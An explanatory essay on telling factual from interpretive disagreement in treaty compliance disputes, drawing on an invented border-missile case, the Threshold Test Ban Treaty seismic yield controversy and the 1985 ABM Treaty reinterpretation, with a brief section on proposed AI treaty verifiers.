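# Factual and interpretive disagreement in treaty compliance disputes

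## What a compliance verdict is made of

A treaty compliance dispute arises when one state accuses another of breaking a treaty that binds them both, and the accused state denies it. Arms control has produced many such disputes, over radars, missiles, chemical weapons and underground nuclear tests. Sometimes the two governments disagree about what the accused state did, and sometimes they agree about that but disagree about what the treaty forbids. Both kinds of dispute look alike from outside, since each consists of an accusation and a denial, but better evidence can resolve only the first kind.

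In an invented case, two neighbours, Arland and Belmark, sign a treaty in which each promises not to "station" missile launchers within 100 kilometres of their border. Belmark has a repair depot 60 kilometres from the border. Each country sends an inspector, and both inspectors take "station" to mean keeping a launcher in the zone overnight. Arland's inspector visits the depot on Tuesday evening and again on Wednesday morning, concludes both times that the tarpaulins there cover four launchers, and reports a breach. Belmark's inspector visits on Wednesday afternoon, concludes that the tarpaulins cover four mobile cranes, and reports compliance. One of them has the facts wrong, and a clear photograph would probably show which.

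In a second version of the case, the inspectors go together, lift the tarpaulins and count four launchers. They agree that the vehicles came on Tuesday for repairs and will leave on Friday. Arland's inspector still takes "station" to cover any overnight stay and reports a breach. Belmark's inspector takes it to mean giving a launcher a permanent base, as an army stations a regiment in a town, and reports none. Their verdicts are still opposed, but a photograph can't resolve the disagreement because they already agree about everything it could show.

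The disagreement over the cranes was factual. A factual disagreement is about what a state did, built or intended, and it would remain even if both sides read the treaty the same way. The disagreement over the word "station" was interpretive, meaning that it was about what the treaty forbids and would remain even if both sides accepted the same facts.

### The three steps

A compliance verdict is a judgment that a state has or has not kept a treaty obligation. When the judgment goes against the state, it has the form of a short argument:

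1. The treaty forbids X.
2. The state did Y.
3. Y is a case of X.

Reaching a compliance verdict takes three steps. The first is a reading, which is one party's settled account of what a provision requires. The second is a finding of fact, and the third, application, joins the two. Disagreements about the reading are interpretive and disagreements about the finding are factual, so these are easy to classify.

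Disagreements over application are harder to classify because they can be factual or interpretive. Suppose the two inspectors agree on a fuller reading, under which stationing a launcher means keeping it somewhere ready for use. They also agree that the four launchers stood in the shed for three days while their crews slept next door, but only Arland's inspector calls this stationing. Asking what would resolve the disagreement helps to classify it. The inspectors may disagree about whether the launchers had working engines, in which case the finding is incomplete and a mechanic can complete it. Or they may agree that the engines were out and could be put back within six hours, but disagree about whether a launcher six hours from firing is "ready". In that case the reading is incomplete, and they need to say more about what the treaty forbids. This method won't classify every case, since a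 determined advocate can describe the same gap as a vague word or as a missing fact.

A verdict of compliance is also harder to support than a verdict of violation, because one launcher is enough to show a violation, while compliance requires that there be no launcher anywhere in the zone on any night. The American arms control official Edward Ifft argues in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005) that an international organization may know enough to say that a state is in breach but should be careful about certifying compliance, because its inspectors may have missed the right site or come on the wrong day. He adds that this caution, taken to extremes, would leave every compliance question open for ever.

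Ifft treats intentions as a difficulty beyond data and its interpretation, and gives the example of Iran's nuclear programme, where governments that agreed on all the other facts would still have to judge what Iran meant to do. An intention is still a fact about a state, even though it can't be observed directly, so a disagreement about it is factual. Whether the intention affects the verdict depends on how the treaty is read. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, prohibits carrying out a nuclear explosion but not preparing for one. Its negotiators discussed this point explicitly, and under the treaty even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection. Two governments could therefore disagree about why a third was digging a test shaft without either answer changing the verdict. A dispute that contains both factual and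 interpretive disagreement, often because the interpretation determines which facts matter, is a mixed dispute.

### Monitoring and verification

Arms control specialists have terms for part of this structure. Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is complying with it. He concedes that in popular usage "verification" covers both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report on possible agreements about AI, uses the stricter sense, defining verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying.

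Inspectors and their governments divide the work according to these definitions. Ifft notes that inspection teams may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". One reason is to keep their visits less confrontational. Another is that a verdict may need information from many sources besides what one team saw on one day. The inspectors of Arland and Belmark announced breaches, which real inspectors leave to their governments.

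Governments have mostly kept that power for themselves, at least in the treaties between Washington and Moscow. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how the two sides agreed to monitor each other with satellites and other remote sensors, and later with data exchanges and on-site inspections as well. The two governments created no independent organization to adjudicate disputes. Each analysed the data and decided for itself whether the other was complying, and could then raise concerns in a consultative commission, a standing body of the treaty parties. Sometimes the reading was in doubt because the treaty language did not clearly identify what complied and what did not. At other times the finding was in doubt because the information about the other state's activities stayed ambiguous even after careful analysis.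 Podvig and Woolf conclude that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment.

A similar pair appears in a list that the physicist Allan Krass published in 1985, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Technology and politics*, of six kinds of conduct that a government might call a violation. Four concern the accused state's own conduct: deliberate cheating, acts against the spirit of an agreement, breaches through negligence, and lawful acts that make verification harder. The other two depend on the relation between accuser and accused. One is ambiguous activity that results from differing interpretations of a provision, such as the Soviet deployment of the SS-19 missile, which counted as a forbidden "heavy" missile only under an interpretation that the United States had announced alone. The other is activity that looks like a violation because the accuser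 has too little information or has misread it. Krass thought that neither was a violation in any meaningful sense. That is fair where the treaty is badly drafted or the accuser is mistaken, but it is too broad as a general rule, since a state can also adopt a strained reading in order to do what it promised not to do.

The word "interpretation" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to data or to treaty language. Ifft's section on the problem of "interpretation" covers both. Interpretive disagreement, as defined above, concerns only the treaty text. An analyst who must decide whether a seismic trace comes from an earthquake or a bomb is interpreting data, and an error there belongs to the finding because it is an error about what happened.

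### Law or fact

International lawyers have used a version of this distinction for a century. The usual starting point is *The Mavrommatis Palestine Concessions* (1924), a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court. Mavrommatis, a Greek national, held contracts from the Ottoman authorities to build tramways and supply electricity and water in Jerusalem and Jaffa. Greece complained that Britain, which governed Palestine under a League mandate, had refused since 1921 to recognise his rights in full. Britain replied that the Court had no power to hear the case. The mandate allowed the Court to hear only disputes about "the interpretation or the application" of its provisions that negotiation could not settle, so the judges first had to decide whether there was a dispute. They defined one as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", and also described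 it as a clash between two parties' legal views or interests.

Christoph Schreuer, a scholar of investment law, rightly calls this definition broad. Because it uses the word "or", a disagreement on either point is enough to make a dispute. The Court therefore did not need to classify the Greek complaint as one kind or the other. The judgment is good authority that both kinds exist, but it offers no method for telling them apart.

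The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the successor court, goes a little further by listing treaty interpretation and fact separately. Under Article 36(2), a state may declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over four classes of legal dispute: the interpretation of a treaty; any question of international law; the existence of any fact that, if proved, would put a state in breach of its international obligations; and the reparation owed for the breach. Article 53 also refers to both fact and law. When one side fails to appear, the judges must satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is well founded "in fact and law" before finding for it.

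The Statute's entry on facts covers only a fact that would amount to a breach if proved, and nobody can identify such a fact without already having some view of what the obligation is. In the invented case, the three nights in a repair shed are such a fact on Arland's reading but irrelevant on Belmark's. Although the Statute separates questions of fact from questions of interpretation, the factual question still depends partly on the interpretive one.

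### How lawyers arrive at a reading

Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set rules for interpreting treaties, so one side of an interpretive disagreement can have a better reading than the other. Miles notes in *Implied Terms in Treaties* (2025) that courts regularly confirm that Articles 31 and 32 reflect customary international law. The rules in those two articles can therefore bind states that never joined the Convention, such as the United States.

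Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "station" tends to favour Belmark, since people speak of stationing a regiment but seldom of stationing a car at a garage. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. An annex that lists each country's permanent bases but omits its depots would also support Belmark. The treaty's purpose might favour Arland. If the two states wanted to rule out a surprise attack, a launcher in a shed near the border is worrying regardless of why it is there.

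The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement. If both countries had repaired launchers near the border for ten years without protest from either, that would be strong evidence for Belmark, but it would prove very little if Belmark alone had done so over Arland's objections. The interpreter must also consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties, and give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.

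The negotiating record, which can include positions that negotiators later gave up, ranks below the sources in Article 31. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning already reached. The interpreter may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

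Article 33 covers treaties with authentic texts in several languages. Each text has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same in all of them. Suppose the Belmarkian text uses a verb closer to "be present". If the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove the difference, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Ifft regards differing interpretations as a standing risk for any agreement in more than one language.

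Miles recalls that in 1949, before these rules existed, the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht complained that the field had filled up with technical maxims that lawyers used to support opposing contentions. The Convention consolidated most of them into one general method. But the method doesn't fix how much weight each element gets, so a careful interpreter who relies more on purpose can disagree with an equally careful one who relies more on usage. Miles accepts that some subjectivity is unavoidable and sees the rules as a way to limit it.

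Interpretive disputes also raise factual questions about the treaty's history, such as what the negotiators said and whether anyone protested in the years that followed. These questions have true and false answers, but the answers do not change what the accused state did. For example, the American reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1985 set off a long fight over such historical records, but the dispute was still interpretive.

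### What an AI verifier would do

An AI verifier is an AI system that uses monitoring data and treaty text to report whether a state has complied. For the Belmark depot, it might receive dated satellite images, the gate log and the treaty. It would identify the vehicles, decide what "station" means, and return a verdict, perhaps with reasons. It would be making a judgment that governments have not let their inspectors make.

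The pieces of an AI verifier exist separately, mostly as proposals. At the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump announced an American effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system could improve how members collect, compare and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to. For monitoring, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes checking nuclear arms remotely by what it calls "cooperative technical means". The closest proposal for interpreting the text is *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), although its agents would read a treaty to govern their own conduct, not to judge someone else's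 as a verifier would. It proposes that states deploy AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty, and considers whether these agents could apply the Vienna Convention rules or would need special rules and tribunals of their own.

A treaty can also limit AI itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's large-scale AI development, and warns that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. One possible rule it considers caps the number of operations used to train a model. A numerical cap leaves less room for rival readings than a word like "station", but the parties must still agree on what to count when a developer duplicates operations. The paper sets aside whether such a cap would make anyone safer. A compliance verdict does not depend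 on that, since a state can fully comply with a useless rule.

Two rivals are unlikely to trust a single AI verifier, especially one that the other side built, so each would probably have its own. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* (2026), an analysis of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms the parties inspected each other. Replacing those inspectors with two AI verifiers, one for each government, is only a proposal, and no arms control treaty provides for it. The problem at the depot would also remain. Each verifier could have its own data and training, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that language models can apply even a clearly written rule differently. If Arland's verifier reported a breach and Belmark's reported none, no one could tell from the verdicts alone whether the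 verifiers had detected different vehicles or interpreted a word differently.

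## Disagreement over what happened

One way to tell whether a disagreement is factual or interpretive is to ask whether it would end if both governments had a complete record of events and accepted it as accurate. If it would, the disagreement is factual, and otherwise it is interpretive. The record would include everything that a camera, an instrument or a witness could have picked up, as well as the orders and minutes in the accused state's files. At the Belmark depot, the record would end the argument over launchers and cranes but not the one over the word "station".

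The record has to describe events in words that both sides can accept. It can say "Four launchers stood in the shed from Tuesday to Friday", but not "Belmark stationed four launchers", because that wording adopts Arland's reading. The test is a thought experiment, since nobody ever holds such a record. A factual disagreement remains factual even if the evidence is missing or secret.

### Event, size, author and purpose

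Governments can disagree about whether an event took place at all. Seismic networks that monitor for secret nuclear tests also record thousands of earthquakes, and analysts have to tell them apart. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reproduces a Norwegian recording of a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union and a Soviet nuclear test of roughly half a kiloton about a minute later. At the low frequencies that seismologists normally used, the earthquake hides the test completely. A filter that keeps only the high frequencies shows the explosion clearly. Two analysts with the same recording could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether there had been a test.

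They can also agree on the event and disagree about its size, which matters when a treaty sets a numerical limit, or about who was responsible. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. That allegation made two factual claims, one about the attacks and one about their authors, and many American allies believed neither the evidence nor the government that offered it, according to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

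Finally, parties can disagree about purpose. When the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, critics doubted that the plant had anything to do with weapons, though no one doubted that it existed. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it by joining in penalties, so a government's professed doubt about the facts isn't always sincere.

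### A limit of 150 kilotons

The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was about the size of nuclear tests. The treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the hurried bargaining inside the American government that produced this limit. Nixon arrived in Moscow and proposed 100 kilotons. His defence secretary insisted overnight on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the American offer before the Soviets had replied. Both sides understood the limit the same way. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, though both said that they had kept to the limit since 1976.

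An explosion of that size registers on seismometers all over the world, so nobody disputed that the tests had happened, or where. The two governments disagreed about how large the explosions were.

Seismologists estimate the yield in two steps. They start with the P wave, a compressional wave that is usually the first to arrive. At each station they measure its largest amplitude *A* in nanometres, divide by the period *T* of that oscillation in seconds, take the logarithm and add a correction *C* for distance:

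mb = log₁₀(A/T) + C

The average over many stations is the body-wave magnitude, mb. A second formula relates this magnitude to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here *a* is the magnitude that a one-kiloton test would produce at that site, since the logarithm of one is zero, and *b* is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants by fitting a line to earlier explosions whose yields they already know. To get a yield from a magnitude, they turn the formula round:

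Y = 10^((mb − a)/b)

Because the constants are in the exponent, small errors in them have large effects on the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75, an error of 0.1 in *a* changes the estimate by about a third.

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With the Nevada constants, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.69, and the yield is about 491 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With the Semipalatinsk constants, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.20, and the yield is about 158 kilotons. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives slightly different constants for the same two sites, which lead to different yields.

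| Site | a | b | Yield at mb 6.1 | Source of constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 491 kt | Khalturin and colleagues |
| Nevada | 3.87 | 0.86 | 392 kt | National Academies |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 158 kt | Khalturin and colleagues |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.77 | 139 kt | National Academies |

Using the wrong site's constants adds hundreds of kilotons to the estimated yield. Choosing between two credible sets of constants for the right site changes the estimate by only about 20 kilotons, but in this example one estimate is above the 150-kiloton limit and the other is below it. A single magnitude is therefore not enough to determine whether a test close to the limit was legal.

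The two sites need different constants because of the rock deep beneath them. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid and absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American seismologists had seen the effect in a US test called Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

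An earlier misunderstanding may have had the same cause. In 1960 Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test would have in Nevada. Albert Latter, who had co-written the first paper on muffling underground tests, rejected the report because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet report understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

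Both governments could accept every seismogram and still disagree about a bomb's yield, because they disagreed about the constants used to calculate yield from the seismograms. Those constants describe how rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves. The disagreement was entirely factual, since a complete record of events would include the energy that each bomb released.

### The American charges

In April 1976, when the two countries began to observe the limit, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. The next year the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that it should subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula. They recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly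 sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official magnitude correction at 0.2 units and the right one for Semipalatinsk at 0.45. Under their version of the Nevada formula, a magnitude of 6.1 corresponds to 473 kilotons with no correction, 266 with the official one and 130 with theirs. Using the official correction instead of theirs roughly doubles every estimate, so a legal test of 75 kilotons would have been estimated at about 154. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the low correction.

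A cautious correction can be reasonable, because a government that fears a missed violation more than a false alarm may well want to know how large a test could have been. The mistake was to treat that upper limit as the best estimate of the test's actual size.

Officials also misused the random error in seismic estimates. They said the estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might have been 300. That is possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in forty of being measured at 150 or below, and is just as likely to be measured at more than 600. A state that planned to cheat could not count on errors in its favour, especially over many tests.

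By June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was defending the charge on different grounds, telling Congress that the United States called violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But being unable to verify that a state complied is not evidence that it cheated. The same reasoning would have made American violations likely too. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when measured in the same way. If a country often tests close to the limit, some estimates will be above it by chance.

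Other evidence also pointed to the larger correction. Evernden and Marsh used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are barely weakened by the hot rock under Nevada. Yields estimated from uncorrected P waves were three to four times those estimated from the surface waves, and a correction of about 0.45 made the two agree for Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh also noted that the uncorrected yields for the first three years of Soviet underground testing included no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons and a peak around 100 kilotons. This would imply that Soviet designers had hardly tested the small first stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. With the larger correction, the Soviet programme looked much like the American one.

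The critics of the charges were a fairly small circle. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Evernden took part in its workshops. Their agreement carries more weight because the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, came to the same view. Livermore ran some of the first statistical studies of the Soviet yields and concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

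### What the joint experiment measured

More data of the same kind would not have settled the argument. Combining *n* independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of *K*, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. But this reduces only the random error. The wrong correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, and removing that error requires calibration, which means measuring the yield of at least one explosion at the site by other means.

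The treaty's original protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only on ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

That summer they also ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and analysts use the rate at which it shortens to calculate the speed of the shock and then the yield. In a statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the White House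 called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would persuade Moscow to accept routine use of the method.

According to press reports, the first result from the CORRTEX cables put the American test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit. The State Department declared the test in conformity with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismologists had estimated 140 kilotons using the distant measurements that American officials had dismissed as unreliable. Both estimates could be right within their margins of error, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 per cent. At yields near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre throws the CORRTEX estimate off by about 50 kilotons.

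The Soviet test, the first whose yield foreign experts had measured on site, mattered more for the dispute. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes 1991) cites a newspaper report that the American team measured it at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. Both governments kept the official figures secret. The reported figures matched what seismologists had already worked out for Semipalatinsk from P waves. In February 1990 the new Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments agreed on a protocol for monitoring each other's tests, and the treaty came into force that year.

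By then Soviet scientists had also published the yields of many older tests. Sykes checked these figures independently. He built a formula for the Soviet site from explosions elsewhere in the world, adjusted it for the difference in rock, and compared his results with the published yields. For two tests in 1972 he calculated 154 and 138 kilotons, and the Soviets had announced 165 and 140. He concluded that all the tests from 1976 to mid-1988 at Shagan River, where the largest tests at the Semipalatinsk site took place, were consistent with compliance, although he estimated five of them at between 157 and 170 kilotons. His method couldn't exclude an excess of 10 per cent or less, but the estimates of 1976 had been wrong by a factor of about three.

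Better measurement narrowed this gap because both sides were measuring against the same limit, but it took twelve years, only partly because of the seismology. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want to settle the question, since an agreed way of checking the 150-kiloton limit would have strengthened the case for a total ban. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there. Van der Vink and Paine were effectively campaigning for a test ban, and their account of motives is harder to check than their physics, but Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said much the same. He wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as a virtue, because time spent on it would hold off a comprehensive ban.

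### Purpose and intent

A bomb has a definite yield whether or not anyone measures it. The purpose of an action is often just as definite, though it may not always be. If Belmark's files contained a work order for new engines and a mechanic's log, for example, they would show that the launchers had come to the depot for repair. In ordinary cases, the purpose is hard to establish because states guard such files closely.

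But open files can also leave the question unsettled. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could photograph each other's territory freely. In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Krass examines American documents from those years, which show that officials seriously feared a surprise attack. The flights would have made such an attack harder to prepare. The documents also show that the United States had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces first but lacked good information about where to aim them, which the flights would have supplied. A historian who had every document would have to say that the plan served both purposes. If a treaty had banned flights "for targeting", parties with the complete record would still have an interpretive disagreement over whether a flight with both purposes broke the ban.

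SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic weapons that the United States never ratified, ran into this problem over telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Each side could encrypt its telemetry, but neither could engage in "deliberate denial" of information where this impeded verification. The United States could detect that the Soviets were encrypting, but not why. As Krass explains elsewhere in the same SIPRI study, the signals that reveal how heavy a load a missile can throw, which the treaty limited, also help an opponent estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. Encrypting the signals to protect the missile's accuracy, a legitimate secret, would also have hidden the weight it could throw. President Reagan listed the encryption among alleged Soviet violations in January 1984. Biological research raises the same difficulty, since states may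 study a pathogen for defence but not for attack. So did the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose purpose the two governments disputed for years.

Treaty drafters can avoid much of this by limiting things that inspectors can measure. The 150-kiloton limit applies whatever a state hopes to learn from a test. But intention still matters, because designers can't predict a yield exactly, and the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. American officials nicknamed this provision the "whoops" clause. Applying it to a 160-kiloton test requires knowing what yield the designers expected, which the laboratory's own forecast would show. Without that forecast, an analyst could look at many tests. A team aiming at 150 should fall short about as often as it overshoots, so a long run of results around 160 would suggest a higher target. But an analyst using the wrong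 constants for the rock could get the same high results from a team aiming at 150 or below.

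## Disagreement over what the treaty forbids: the ABM Treaty in 1985

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's National Security Advisor, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test missile defences based on new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. Until then American officials had told Congress and the allies that the treaty banned developing and testing missile defences in space, whatever the technology. The argument that followed was about whether the treaty would permit testing a new kind of missile defence in orbit. Neither superpower had carried out such a test, and nobody claimed that either had, so a complete record of events could not have settled the argument.

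The 1972 treaty limited weapons that shoot down long-range missiles in flight. Its preamble links these limits to curbing the arms race, since a country that faces weak defences needs fewer missiles to get through them. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". Its scientists worked on lasers and particle beams, some of which might one day operate from orbit.

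The day after the broadcast, McFarlane received a secret *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* by Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control. Nitze called the law ambiguous and reported that two bodies of lawyers disagreed about it. He asked which reading it would be "wise" for the United States to adopt at that time, and advised against the new one for the moment. The planned five-year, 26-billion-dollar research programme fitted within the old reading even if Congress funded it in full. A change would alarm Congress, the allies and Moscow to gain a freedom the programme would not need for some time. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to claim that freedom at once.

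McFarlane's statement had also surprised George Shultz, the Secretary of State. On 14 October Shultz announced a compromise. He said the new reading was "fully justified", but the point was moot because SDI would keep to the old one as a matter of policy. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) describes the compromise as a retrenchment. On 16 October Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, declared that there was "one correct view" of the treaty and that it allowed unlimited testing, according to *Treaty Interpretation by the Executive Branch* (Kennedy, 1986).

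The older reading is restrictive and McFarlane's is permissive. Most writers at the time called them "narrow" and "broad", but those labels are easy to confuse. Nitze's memorandum, for example, calls the older reading "broader" because it gives the treaty's ban a wider scope.

### The provisions in dispute

The argument was about a few articles of the treaty and one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany it. The Federation of American Scientists has published both documents.

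Article II defines an ABM system as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements ...". The definition continues, after a comma, with "currently consisting of" and a list of three components: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

Article III forbids the parties to deploy ABM systems or components, except for limited numbers of interceptors, launchers and radars at two sites. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Article IV lifts Article III's limits for systems that a party is developing or testing at an agreed test range. Under Article V(1), each party undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems ..." that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land.

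Agreed Statement D deals with technology that did not yet exist. The heads of the two delegations initialled it on 26 May 1972, the day the treaty was signed. It refers to the obligation not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III provides, but does not mention development or testing. If systems "based on other physical principles" were "created in the future", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the parties would discuss and agree "specific limitations" on them. The negotiators already knew of lasers as a possible weapon of this sort.

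### How each reading works

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's Legal Adviser, made the fullest legal case for the permissive reading. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published a similar one by Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article II covers only systems that serve the stated purpose and also consist of the kinds of component that existed in 1972.
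2. When Article V(1) bans mobile "ABM systems or components", it therefore bans only mobile interceptors, launchers and radars of those kinds.
3. A laser weapon works on other physical principles, so only Statement D applies to it.
4. Statement D restricts deployment and leaves development and testing alone.
5. The United States may therefore develop and test laser weapons anywhere, including in orbit.

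The main support for the first premise is that Statement D, which forbids deploying lasers, would otherwise be superfluous. If Article II covered every technology, Article III would already forbid deploying them, because its exceptions are only for interceptors, launchers and radars. Holmes and Weinrod regard it as a basic legal norm that every provision should have some force. They add that Article V and Agreed Statement E both list development and testing alongside deployment, so the drafters knew how to ban all three and did not do so in Statement D. The word "created" also supports their reading, because, according to Nitze, both governments agreed that creating a system could include researching, developing and testing it.

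Several of the treaty's negotiators defended the restrictive reading, among them Raymond Garthoff and the delegation's legal adviser, John Rhinelander. So did Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. The premises of their case are:

1. Article II defines an ABM system by what it does, and the list after "currently" only describes what such systems consisted of in 1972.
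2. A laser weapon built to shoot down strategic missiles is therefore an ABM system.
3. Article V(1) bans the development, testing and deployment of any ABM system that is mobile or based in space.
4. Statement D adds to Article III, which concerns deployment at fixed sites on land, and does not loosen Article V(1).
5. The United States may therefore develop and test laser weapons only at fixed sites on land.

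On this reading, the word "created" refers to fixed lasers, which either side could build and try out on a test range. Garthoff answered the charge that Statement D would be superfluous by arguing that the treaty contains other redundancies, as does Sofaer's version of it, and that no rule forbids them. The negotiators had also settled Statement D before they finished the wording of Article III, so it was not redundant when they wrote it.

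The argument from superfluous words can also count against the permissive reading. Rhinelander pointed out that if the list in Article II were complete, the drafters would have had no reason to include "currently". Sofaer could answer that leaving a whole agreed statement without a purpose is worse than leaving a single adverb without one. But Statement D uses the phrase "ABM systems based on other physical principles", and if an ABM system must consist of 1972 components, no such system could exist. Harbour thinks this completely overturns the permissive definition. This is the strongest argument from the text, because Sofaer's supporters have to give "ABM system" one meaning in Statement D and a different one in Article V(1).

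Harbour also relies on the comma before "currently consisting of". In English, a comma there usually means that the phrase adds information about the noun without narrowing it. The comma is weak evidence, however, because the treaty's English and Russian texts are equally authentic, and Russian grammar requires a comma before such a participial phrase whether or not it narrows the noun.

### One laser test, two verdicts

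Suppose the United States puts a laser on a satellite, uses it to destroy a strategic missile launched as a target, and then brings the satellite down. The American and Soviet governments both know the date, the orbit and the power of the beam. They agree that the test was meant to show whether such a laser could stop a Soviet attack, and that the United States has no other satellite like it.

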